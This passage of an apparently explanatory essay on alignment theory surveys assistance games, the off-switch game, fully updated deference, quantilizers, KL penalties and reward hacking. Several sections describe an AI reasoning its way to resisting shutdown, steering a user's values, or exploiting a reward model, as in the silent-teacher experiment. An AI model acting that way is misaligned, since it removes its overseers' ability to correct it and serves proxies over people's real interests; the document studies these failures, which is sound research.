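- **Requiring both selves to be at least as satisfied as if it had left her alone** rules out the videos, but it rules out the piano too.
- **An equal average** favours the piano, by 6 to 5.5 for the videos.

The average gives the most appealing answer, but only for some weights. If w is the later self's weight, the piano is worth 4 + 4w and the videos are worth 1 + 9w. The assistant leaves her alone if w is below 1/4, encourages the piano if w is between 1/4 and 3/5, and chooses the videos if w is above 3/5. Suppose the assistant then finds a way to make her later self value the videos at 12. The upper limit falls to 3/7, and equal weights now favour the videos. Whether a weight is safe may therefore depend on how much the assistant can change her later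 values.

Pettigrew responds to the problem of adapting by giving less weight to selves whose values are further from present ones. This would count against the videos, but distance alone doesn't distinguish improvement from corruption, so the weighting would also count against the piano and against a change of heart by someone who began with cruel values.

The assistant also can't rely on people being glad afterwards. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. But if she conceives now, she will love her child and would not exchange that child for another. Her later gladness would be sincere, yet it seems a poor reason not to wait. Later regret can mislead too. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing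 it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. An assistant that aimed at later satisfaction might discourage people from developing better taste.

The assistant could instead ask the user's permission before changing her values. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness but would like to become a little more frivolous, and could do so by spending time with his friend Gail. The user might likewise want to become someone who loves the piano but not someone who loves the videos. Pettigrew denies that a person's wishes about her own values should be enough to rule out a choice when she is deciding for herself. Giving her a veto is easier to defend when someone else would be changing her values. Her permission would still count only if she understood what she was agreeing to and the assistant had not shaped her answer. Paul's examples cast doubt on whether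 she could understand it.

### Clearer values and merely different ones

Some changes in a person's values are refinements, in which they work out more precisely what they already care about. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain conditions, a person should expect to gain from such refinement. They illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Any division seems to help one at the other's expense, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Each can then have what matters to them without anyone needing an exchange rate between their utilities.

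The theorem for a single person works similarly. Suppose someone values "an evening out" at 5. On reflection she will distinguish a quiet dinner from a party, and she expects to find one worth 8 and the other worth 2, though she can't yet say which. Before reflecting, she gets a mixture worth 5 on average, but afterwards she can choose the one worth 8. Breaking an option into parts raises the value she can expect, because she can pick the best part instead of getting an average of them.

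The proof requires that her present value for an option equal the value she expects to give it after reflection, and that she be uncertain about what reflection will reveal. London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from transformative change. The distinction matters for Aneri, who now values police life at 3 but expects to value it at 10. She fails the first condition, so the theorem gives her no reason to join the police. The same is true of the user if she can foresee what the videos would do to her.

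But the conditions concern what a person expects, not how her values come to change. A drug might change someone's tastes at random, making her love either dinners or parties and dislike the other. If she can't predict which, her present value for an evening out can still equal its expected later value, and the arithmetic is the same as before. She gains 3 by her new tastes, though she may have gained nothing by her old ones. An AI could exploit this by pushing a user in a direction that it chose and she couldn't foresee.

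London and Mohseni mean the theorem to cover commitments that a person already endorses and then specifies more exactly, which excludes the drug. That restriction isn't part of the mathematics, so somebody has to judge whether a given change was a clarification. Even a real clarification may be unwelcome to others, since a cruel person can also discover more precisely what he enjoys. Pettigrew suggests we might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a future self who has come to approve of oppression. To apply this, an AI would need to know which values are impermissible, and it couldn't find out by averaging the selves whose values are in question.

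## Probability distributions over utility functions

Pettigrew's rule commits Aneri to one compromise. An AI could instead keep several candidate utility functions, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as it learns more.

### Doubt and disagreement

Researchers use the phrase "distribution over utility functions" both for one agent's uncertainty about a single true function and for the real spread of values among many people. The arithmetic can be the same for both. Suppose an assistant is ordering lunch for a new colleague and thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants lamb and a 40% chance that she wants lentils. Her utility is 10 for the dish she wants, 0 for the other, and 7 for mushroom pie in either case. The expected utilities are then 6 for lamb, 4 for lentils and 7 for the pie.

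Suppose the assistant orders for a hundred colleagues and knows that 60 want lamb and 40 want lentils. If they must all eat the same dish, the average values of lamb, lentils and pie are again 6, 4 and 7. With one colleague, the assistant should ask what she wants if asking loses less than 3 in value, because it can then order a dish worth 10 instead of pie. With a hundred, it has nothing left to find out, so it should order sixty portions of lamb and forty of lentils, or pie if the kitchen will cook only one dish. Lamb would probably please a single colleague, but ordering it for all hundred would certainly leave forty of them with a lunch they don't want.

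An AI that sees only pooled ratings may not be able to tell whether they come from several people who disagree or from one person whose preferences are hard to infer.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define it, the game lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player and their effects, a set of possible goals, and a reward that depends on which goal is the true one. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each goal. When the human acts, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

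P(goal | her action) ∝ P(her action | goal) × P(goal)

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the goals that remain possible, including any benefit from learning more. The first factor on the right describes how someone with a given goal would behave. This is the planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so the designer has to supply it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small game of this kind to work out when a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out the old papers in a woman's attic. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants the space, which would make the clear-out worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she treasures the papers, which would make it worth −15. The robot has three options:

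- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Announcing the plan and letting her switch it off is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if she always decides correctly.

The robot should wait for her, even if consulting her carried a penalty as high as 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

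People also make mistakes. If the woman gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5e, which is still more than 2.5 as long as e is below 39%. This threshold is lower when the robot is more confident.

| Robot's confidence that she wants the space | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which it acts without her |
|---|---|---|---|
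| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and loses something if she might err. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also derived a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

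σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty about the action's value, but if her decisions don't depend on that value, s is zero and the robot has no reason to wait for her.

Designers who exaggerate a robot's uncertainty about the utility function to make it safer also make it less useful. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and its helpfulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

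Some current AI agents follow a similar rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks for clarification only if it expects the answer to be informative enough to justify asking. It also notes that handing over a decision is most valuable before an irreversible step, such as the robot shredding the papers.

### Reading a written objective as evidence

Designers often write a reward function themselves. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice builds a robot called Rob to cross dirt and grass, and Rob later comes across lava. Inference then has four steps:

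1. Rob starts with a prior over how much Alice values each kind of terrain, including lava.
2. Alice writes a reward function that works well on her training map. The map has no lava, and she doesn't think about it.
3. For each candidate for her true reward, Rob works out how good the behaviour produced by Alice's function would have been on the training map. The better it would have been, the more likely she was to write that function. No route on the map crossed lava, so Rob learns about dirt and grass but remains as unsure about lava as before.
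4. Rob chooses a route, allowing for the doubt that remains.

In step 4, Rob needs a rule other than maximising expected reward. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 3 points, and the lava itself is equally likely to be worth 4, 0 or −4. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the shortcut, just as it would if it were certain the lava was worth 0. Unless it can learn more, such a robot plans the same way with a distribution over rewards as with their average. Rob instead chooses the route with the best worst case. The shortcut could lose him a point overall, so he goes the long way round.

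In simulated worlds where 5% of the ground was lava, this method crossed lava less often than a robot that took Alice's function literally. It still helped when neither Alice nor Rob had a direct way to label lava, though less so if Rob relied on a classifier trained only on safe terrain. The same caution would make Rob avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking Alice follow-up questions will be essential.

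### When every hypothesis is wrong

According to its inventors, inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If people have no true utility function, no prior can meet this condition. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to assistance games in general, because they represent uncertainty about which utility function people have but assume that they have one.

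The resulting distribution can put nearly all its probability on one hypothesis even when none of them fits the data. Suppose the household robot considers only two hypotheses about the woman with the attic. A sentimental person would keep each paper with probability 80%, and a tidy person would keep it with probability 30%. She has no settled view, and when she sorts a hundred papers, she keeps 60. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds that she is sentimental by (0.8/0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.7)⁴⁰, or more than 6,000. The robot is now almost certain that she is sentimental, though a sentimental person would be expected to keep about 80. To notice that 60 fits neither hypothesis, the robot would need a separate check, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given.

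Gaps in her preferences can also make her look unreliable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational, since she may choose differently next time. If the woman can't weigh space against keepsakes, the robot may treat her changing choices as a high error rate, which gives it a reason to act without her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems must be able to represent incomplete preferences, and they also prove that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which presents an earlier version of this work, leaves open whether designers could choose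 priors that favour deferring.

A robot can be impossible to correct even when one of its hypotheses is true. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot taking turns to add blocks to a stack of two. There are two possible target shapes: one needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, and the robot initially assigns it a probability of b.

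If she places her block at the side, a robot that assumes she is simply building learns little, because someone with the other target would do the same half the time. Its probability for her target rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is less than 1/3, this is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, it would have put its own at the side. It completes the wrong shape whichever move she makes.

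The outcome is better if the robot assumes that she chooses her moves to inform it. She could have built upwards to show that she wanted the other shape, so a block at the side now reveals her target, whatever the robot believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. They call the pairing of moves and goals an emergent convention. The convention lets her communicate her goal only if she already has one.

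Other results show that uncertainty about human preferences does not always make an agent defer to people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a finding by Carey that an agent with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within an assistance game. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an uncertain agent also might not defer because it might not value learning, or might not be sure of learning what people actually prefer.

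### When the AI has learned enough

The argument for accepting shutdown also weakens as the AI learns. *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI considers three utility functions equally likely, and the best outcome under each is worth 1 under that function and 0 under the others. If the AI picks one and maximises it, the expected value is 1/3. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want less efficiently, for an expected value of, say, 0.6, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the AI could also refuse, study people until it knows which function is true, and then maximise that one. The value of doing so is close to 1, so by its own calculation the AI should resist shutdown.

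In an example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. People object to all three, but the AI discovers that their favourite colour is red and fills the universe with red paperclips. People would end up better off if one of the three utility functions were true.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people doesn't solve the problem. If the AI can learn nothing about the true utility function from people's behaviour, it has no reason to expect them to pursue that function after a shutdown. Leaving some doubt that no evidence could remove doesn't help either, because the AI would then maximise the average of the remaining functions, which is itself a fixed utility function.

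Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to develop assistance games, gave several replies:

- An AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave every better hypothesis a probability of zero.
- If the AI's function is slightly wrong but still secures 99.9% of the value people could have had, they would probably do worse without it.
- Continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless the AI knows that people would allow it, it should ask permission.

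Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule we now know how to write to settle far from human values. He added that an AI with a perfect rule still wouldn't let us switch it off, although we would never need to.

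Russell's first reply is strong against the paperclip example, since a broad prior would include many hypotheses that fit human behaviour better. It is weaker if people have no true utility function, because then every hypothesis in even the broadest prior is false. His second reply has a similar problem, because "99.9% of the value" has no definite meaning without a true function. Some outcomes would still be bad, though, on any plausible account of what people want.

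Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by giving shutdown instructions lexical priority instead of relying on doubt. The AI compares options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers its task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can justify disobedience. They show that this meets the requirements for a useful AI that neither resists shutdown nor tries to bring it about, but they find the priority hard to learn from preference data. If designers have to build it in, the AI follows their rule whether or not people have a true utility function.

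*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes a different assumption by letting the human's preference change between rounds. But each round still has a correct preference, which determines the reward both players receive.

### A common unit for rival hypotheses

The robot in the attic compared a gain of 10 under one hypothesis with a loss of 15 under another. That comparison assumes that the two hypotheses share a scale. Suppose the robot knows only which option is better under each hypothesis, and scores the better option 1 and the worse option 0. With probabilities of 60% for "she wants space" and 40% for "she treasures the papers", clearing the attic has the higher expected utility, 0.6 to 0.4. But the units are arbitrary, as they were for the two travellers, and if we double every utility under the second hypothesis, keeping the papers has the higher expected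 utility, 0.8 to 0.6. The probabilities measure only how likely each hypothesis is to be true, so they can't determine how much is at stake under each one.

Planning for the worst case also requires a common zero. Suppose Rob has two routes, worth 5 and 3 under one hypothesis and 1 and 2 under another. The second route has the better worst case, by 2 to 1. If we add 4 to both values under the second hypothesis, making them 5 and 6, the first route has the better worst case, by 5 to 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points for the zero. The average behaviour on the training map worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary.

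Philosophers use the term "intertheoretic" for comparisons between rival hypotheses about value, as opposed to "interpersonal" ones. Intertheoretic comparisons are easier in one respect than Adam and Eve's negotiations, because hypotheses can't lie or make threats. Armstrong sets out axioms for a fair conversion between utility functions. Each function is rescaled separately, and the results are added, weighted by their probabilities. The conversion should depend only on the values of the available strategies. Relabelling the strategies shouldn't change it, and neither should adding one that has the same value as an existing strategy under every candidate function.

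These conditions rule out some methods but leave many. Zero-to-one scaling meets the condition that copies must not matter, since listing a strategy twice doesn't change the best or worst value. Scaling by variance across the list fails it, because a second copy changes the average and the spread. A stricter condition, that irrelevant alternatives must never affect the result, conflicts with ignoring labels. Without this stricter condition, the result can depend on options that nobody is considering, as it did for Adam and Eve. Since the axioms don't settle the choice of unit, whoever builds the AI has to adopt one by convention.

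### Keeping people's differences

If the distribution describes real disagreement, an AI shouldn't try to narrow it down to one utility function. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) try to preserve the differences between people by describing each person in words. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short account of the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

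Sorensen and colleagues tested this on six datasets covering American and British opinions, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot replies. The second model trained on half the raters and predicted the ratings of the other half. They measured how much useful information a profile contained by comparing this model's errors with those of a model that knew nothing about the rater. On the four largest datasets, the best profiles preserved over 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarised. These profiles were also more informative than demographic facts on every dataset that included such facts, except the American opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

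Sorting raters into two groups, each with a shared profile, kept 60% of the useful information about toxicity ratings and 51% for the American survey. Raters were harder to group on hate speech and moral judgements. The profiles also affected the model's predictions in sensible ways. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the model gave a 94% chance of "immoral" for a profile that stressed the collective good and a 92% chance of "moral" for one that stressed individual liberty.

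The 70% figure measures how well profiles predict ratings, not whether they describe people's actual values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Letting people correct their own profiles would help. But even with perfect profiles, the method wouldn't determine what a chatbot should say about vaccines to an audience that included both kinds of people, because it has no rule for turning many predicted judgements into one action.

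Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, go further and learn a policy for each group. They assume that people largely agree on what values such as safety mean but give them different weights. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, saying which does better on each value and which she prefers overall. The algorithm assigns people to groups, adjusts the groups' weights and the meanings of the values to fit the answers, and repeats.

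The two tests used simulated people. In one, 15 firefighters with five weightings balanced professional practice against saving lives at any cost. In the other, 28 people with 14 weightings judged a car on reaching its destination, safety and comfort. Over ten runs, the learned groups reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences on average, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. For the car, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. The algorithm usually found four groups of firefighters, and between four and six for the car. Fewer than half of the firefighter groups' policies were among the best possible trade-offs, though most came close.

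These simulations had a ground truth, because the researchers chose everyone's weights and what each value meant. Real people may also disagree about what a value means, as the participants who discussed abortion did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each group a policy but no rule for choosing between groups, and a fire brigade with one robot can't run four policies at once. The brigade could average the groups' weights, but since each group's weights add up to 1, it would be assuming that every group has the same amount at stake. It could let the largest group decide, but then the robot might ignore the other groups' weights at every fire.

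## Quantilizers: limiting how hard a doubtful objective is pursued

Whichever weights the fire brigade gave its robot, the robot would search for the highest-scoring action, and the harder it searched, the more Goodhart's law would apply. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that searches less hard. Her quantilizer uses a doubtful objective to choose among ordinary actions, but it can raise the probability of any one of them only by a limited amount.

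### How a quantilizer chooses

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer needs a proxy U, a fraction q and a base distribution. The base distribution gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person doing the same job would take it, and the designers assume that it is mostly safe. For each decision, the quantilizer goes through four steps:

1. Score every action by its expected U.
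2. Rank the actions from best to worst.
3. Go down the list, adding up the actions' base probabilities, until they total q. If the last action would take the total above q, count only part of its probability.
4. Pick one of the counted actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

With q = 1, the agent samples its actions from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

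*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples with a rotten one in it. Suppose there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one scores highest for sweetness. A maximiser always takes it. A random pick gets it one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the ten best-scoring apples, so it gets the rotten one one time in ten.

### The bound and why it is the best available

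A quantilizer divides the base probability of the actions it keeps by q and gives the others zero. If Q(a) is its probability of taking action a, and B(a) is the base probability, then Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, provided it is never negative. Then

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × [sum of B(a) × c(a)]

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. With q = 1%, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most a hundred times the base distribution's, as in the rotten apple example.

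The proof doesn't require anyone to know what the costs are. If Adam and Eve disagree about which outcomes are harmful, the bound holds for his costs and for hers, and they can apply it without deciding how to weigh his against hers.

Taylor also proved that no other method can achieve a higher expected U with the same guaranteed limit on expected cost. Ryan Carey sets out the argument in *when to use quantilization*. If we know only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k, all of that cost might lie on the action whose probability an agent raises by the largest factor, t. The agent's expected cost could then be t × k, so it can guarantee a lower cost only by lowering t. With t fixed at 1/q, an agent gets the highest expected U by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows and the rest none, as a quantilizer does. A commenter on *explained simply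 quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers can specify safe behaviour but know almost nothing about the costs of departing from it.

The same argument helps in choosing q. The guaranteed overall result is the expected U minus k/q. If U is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee 1 − q/2 − k/q is highest when q = √(2k). For k = 0.005, the best q is 10%, which guarantees 0.9, while plain imitation (q = 1) guarantees 0.495. If k is 0.5 or more, imitation is best. But k has to be in the proxy's units, so somebody must still decide how many points of U to subtract for a given harm.

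The bound also assumes that whatever the proxy omits is harmful. Suppose a factory worker smells gas on one shift in a thousand and stops the production line. If U counts only output, stopping the line scores badly, and a quantilizer with a small q will never do it. Carey points out that if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the possible losses are limited, plain maximisation may do better than quantilizing.

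### From one choice to many

Suppose a person doing some job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision. A quantilizer with q = 1% raises this to at most one in 10,000, which may be acceptable for a single decision. The total risk grows if the agent makes many separate decisions.

| Independent decisions | Chance of a catastrophe under the base distribution | Highest possible chance with q = 1% |
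|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 99.3% |

The risk is greater if the catastrophe takes several steps that are harmless separately. Suppose it takes three, and people take each one independently one time in a hundred. The base probability of all three is again one in a million. But if each step is in the top 1% by the proxy, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately will take all three every time. Ranking whole three-step plans instead would restore the limit of one in 10,000. But the agent could then improve on human behaviour only by choosing among the best 1% of whole plans, which leaves less room to improve each step as plans get longer.

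Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends quantilization to long sequences of decisions in an environment with finitely many states. Each action in each state carries an unknown penalty, and the penalties add up over time. Designers assume a limit on the expected total penalty under a reference policy, such as human behaviour. The agent's worst-case penalty then depends on the largest factor by which it takes any action in any state more often than the reference policy does. The agent gives up some reward to keep that factor small.

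Kosoy showed that an agent of this kind needs to know only its current state, and that it can use the same policy at every step if it discounts the future at a constant rate. A computer can find the policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than maximising. The method assumes that the penalty for an action depends only on the current state, so it can handle the three-step catastrophe only if the state records which steps the agent has already taken.

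### Where a trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer assumes that ordinary behaviour is rarely catastrophic, which is a much weaker assumption than that we have the true utility function. People who disagree about who should wash the dishes still agree that burning the house down is worse than either answer. However, someone still has to make the value judgement that ordinary behaviour is a good enough starting point, which it was not in a segregated town, for example.

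*Embedded Agency* discusses where trusted distributions could come from. Random actions are a poor source because almost none of them would lead a robot to make coffee, for example, so q would have to be tiny to get any. The main candidate is human imitation. If people steering the robot with a joystick succeed half the time, and the proxy detects success, then picking from the top 25% of their attempts should work nearly every time.

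Imitation also makes some strange strategies unlikely. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI could reduce deaths from cancer by making another fatal disease more common. People hardly ever try this, so a quantilizer would hardly ever do it either. Similarly, a satisficer, which accepts anything above a threshold, could well build a maximiser to do its work, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if the people it imitates rarely do. AI researchers might build maximisers more often than other people, so imitating them would give less protection.

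Quantilizing also limits capability. A quantilizer can produce a plan reliably only if q is about as small as the plan's base probability. If one human research plan in a billion would cure some disease, q has to be about one in a billion. The bound then allows a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million to become certain. A quantilizer is useful when good plans are much more common than disastrous ones, and it cannot produce a plan that no human would ever think of.

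### Choosing the best of N samples

Developers of language models often use a similar method, best-of-N sampling. The model generates N answers, a reward model predicts how people would rate them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer can be selected only if the model generates it at least once in N tries, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. The best of 100 therefore has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%.

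The quantilizer gets a slightly higher score for the same risk. Its choice is on average at percentile 99.5 of the base distribution, compared with 99.0 for the best of 100, which fails to reach the top 1% about 37% of the time. A higher proxy score can be a disadvantage, though. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers:

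- a good one, with probability 49%, quality 0.9 and score 0.62
- a mediocre one, with probability 49%, quality 0.6 and score 0.48
- a "hack", with probability 2%, quality 0.4 and score 0.64

A maximiser always picks the hack. The table shows the average quality if we apply milder methods to the same answers.

| Strength | Best of N | Quantilizer with q = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
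| N = 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| N = 10 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| N = 50 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Both methods help at first and then do harm, and at N = 50 the quantilizer is as bad as the maximiser. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, average quality under best-of-N sampling changes direction at most once as N grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this N but needs true quality scores as input, so without a ground truth one can know that a peak exists and still not know where it is.

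### The KL penalty

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually restrain it with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, training maximises

average of U under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all answers x of π(x) × ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the ideal result of training, π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, whereas a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer it keeps by the same factor.

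KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so it can be small even if one answer becomes vastly more likely. For example, a model could behave exactly as before, except that it causes the one-in-a-million catastrophe 1% of the time. The table compares this model with milder methods. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 under the new policy.

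| Policy | Largest increase in any probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 3.6 | 49 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 100 times | 4.6 | 99 |
| Original model plus a 1% chance of catastrophe | 10,000 times | 0.08 | 100 |

A KL penalty treats the dangerous model as by far the closest to the original. (The figure for the best of 100 comes from the usual formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case in which the formula grows without limit while the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.)

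### When errors have heavy tails

Whether a model can exploit this weakness depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

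Suppose that before training, a model's answers earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. If training raises that rate to 1%, these answers contribute at least 10 to the average reward, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.15. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers also contributes at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the errors in the reward have a heavy tail and true utility doesn't, nearly all of that reward is error, and the model is no more useful than before training.

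The result is much better with light tails. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an agent that picks at random among all answers scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the agent's average true utility falls back to the base distribution's as q shrinks. Taylor's bound still holds, but the agent takes on more risk without gaining true utility.

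To see which case applies in practice, they sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error.

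Independence between error and quality is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. Even if these errors have light tails and average zero, the highest scores can go mostly to mediocre answers. Hard optimisation reduced true quality in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is probably the reason. Capping the reward prevents heavy tails, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

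### When the base distribution is itself a guess

No one has the true distribution of human behaviour, so in practice the base is a model trained to predict it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this weakens the KL penalty. A careful predictor doesn't rule out actions just because it has never seen them. Suppose people would never do something, but the predictor gives it a 1% chance. An agent that matches the predictor will do it 1% of the time, and its KL divergence will be zero from the predictor but infinite from people. The same problem affects a quantilizer. If the predictor gives a catastrophe a probability of one in 10,000 when the human probability is one in a million, then with q = 1% the upper limit on the quantilizer's probability of causing it rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

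Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation and gives simpler ones more weight. After a new event that is simple to describe, the predictor must assign meaningful probability to the hypothesis that people will now behave quite differently, for example by maximising the AI's reward. An agent can act on that hypothesis with only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

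Nobody can build this predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher who gets more reward the more positive a student's replies sound, and limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 units over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time, and once the silence had started, continuing it added almost nothing to the KL divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-unit version and 89% with the 20-unit version. Making conversations longer, with the same total limit, didn't make the silence rarer. The experiment supports the claim that agents can switch to simple, inhuman behaviour with little KL divergence, but it doesn't test whether behaviour with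 near-maximal reward is simple in general.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, no action gets a higher probability than a human would give it, so Taylor's bound would again hold relative to real people. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute this imitator, and it would still limit how far an AI could surpass humans.

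*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a more practical method for a group of existing models. The method draws an answer from one model at random and computes the probability that each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. With s = 1, it rejects an answer if even one model gives it zero probability. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. The method needs at least s of the models to be safe, which is doubtful if all of them learned the same fault from the same data.

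### Penalising where the agent ends up

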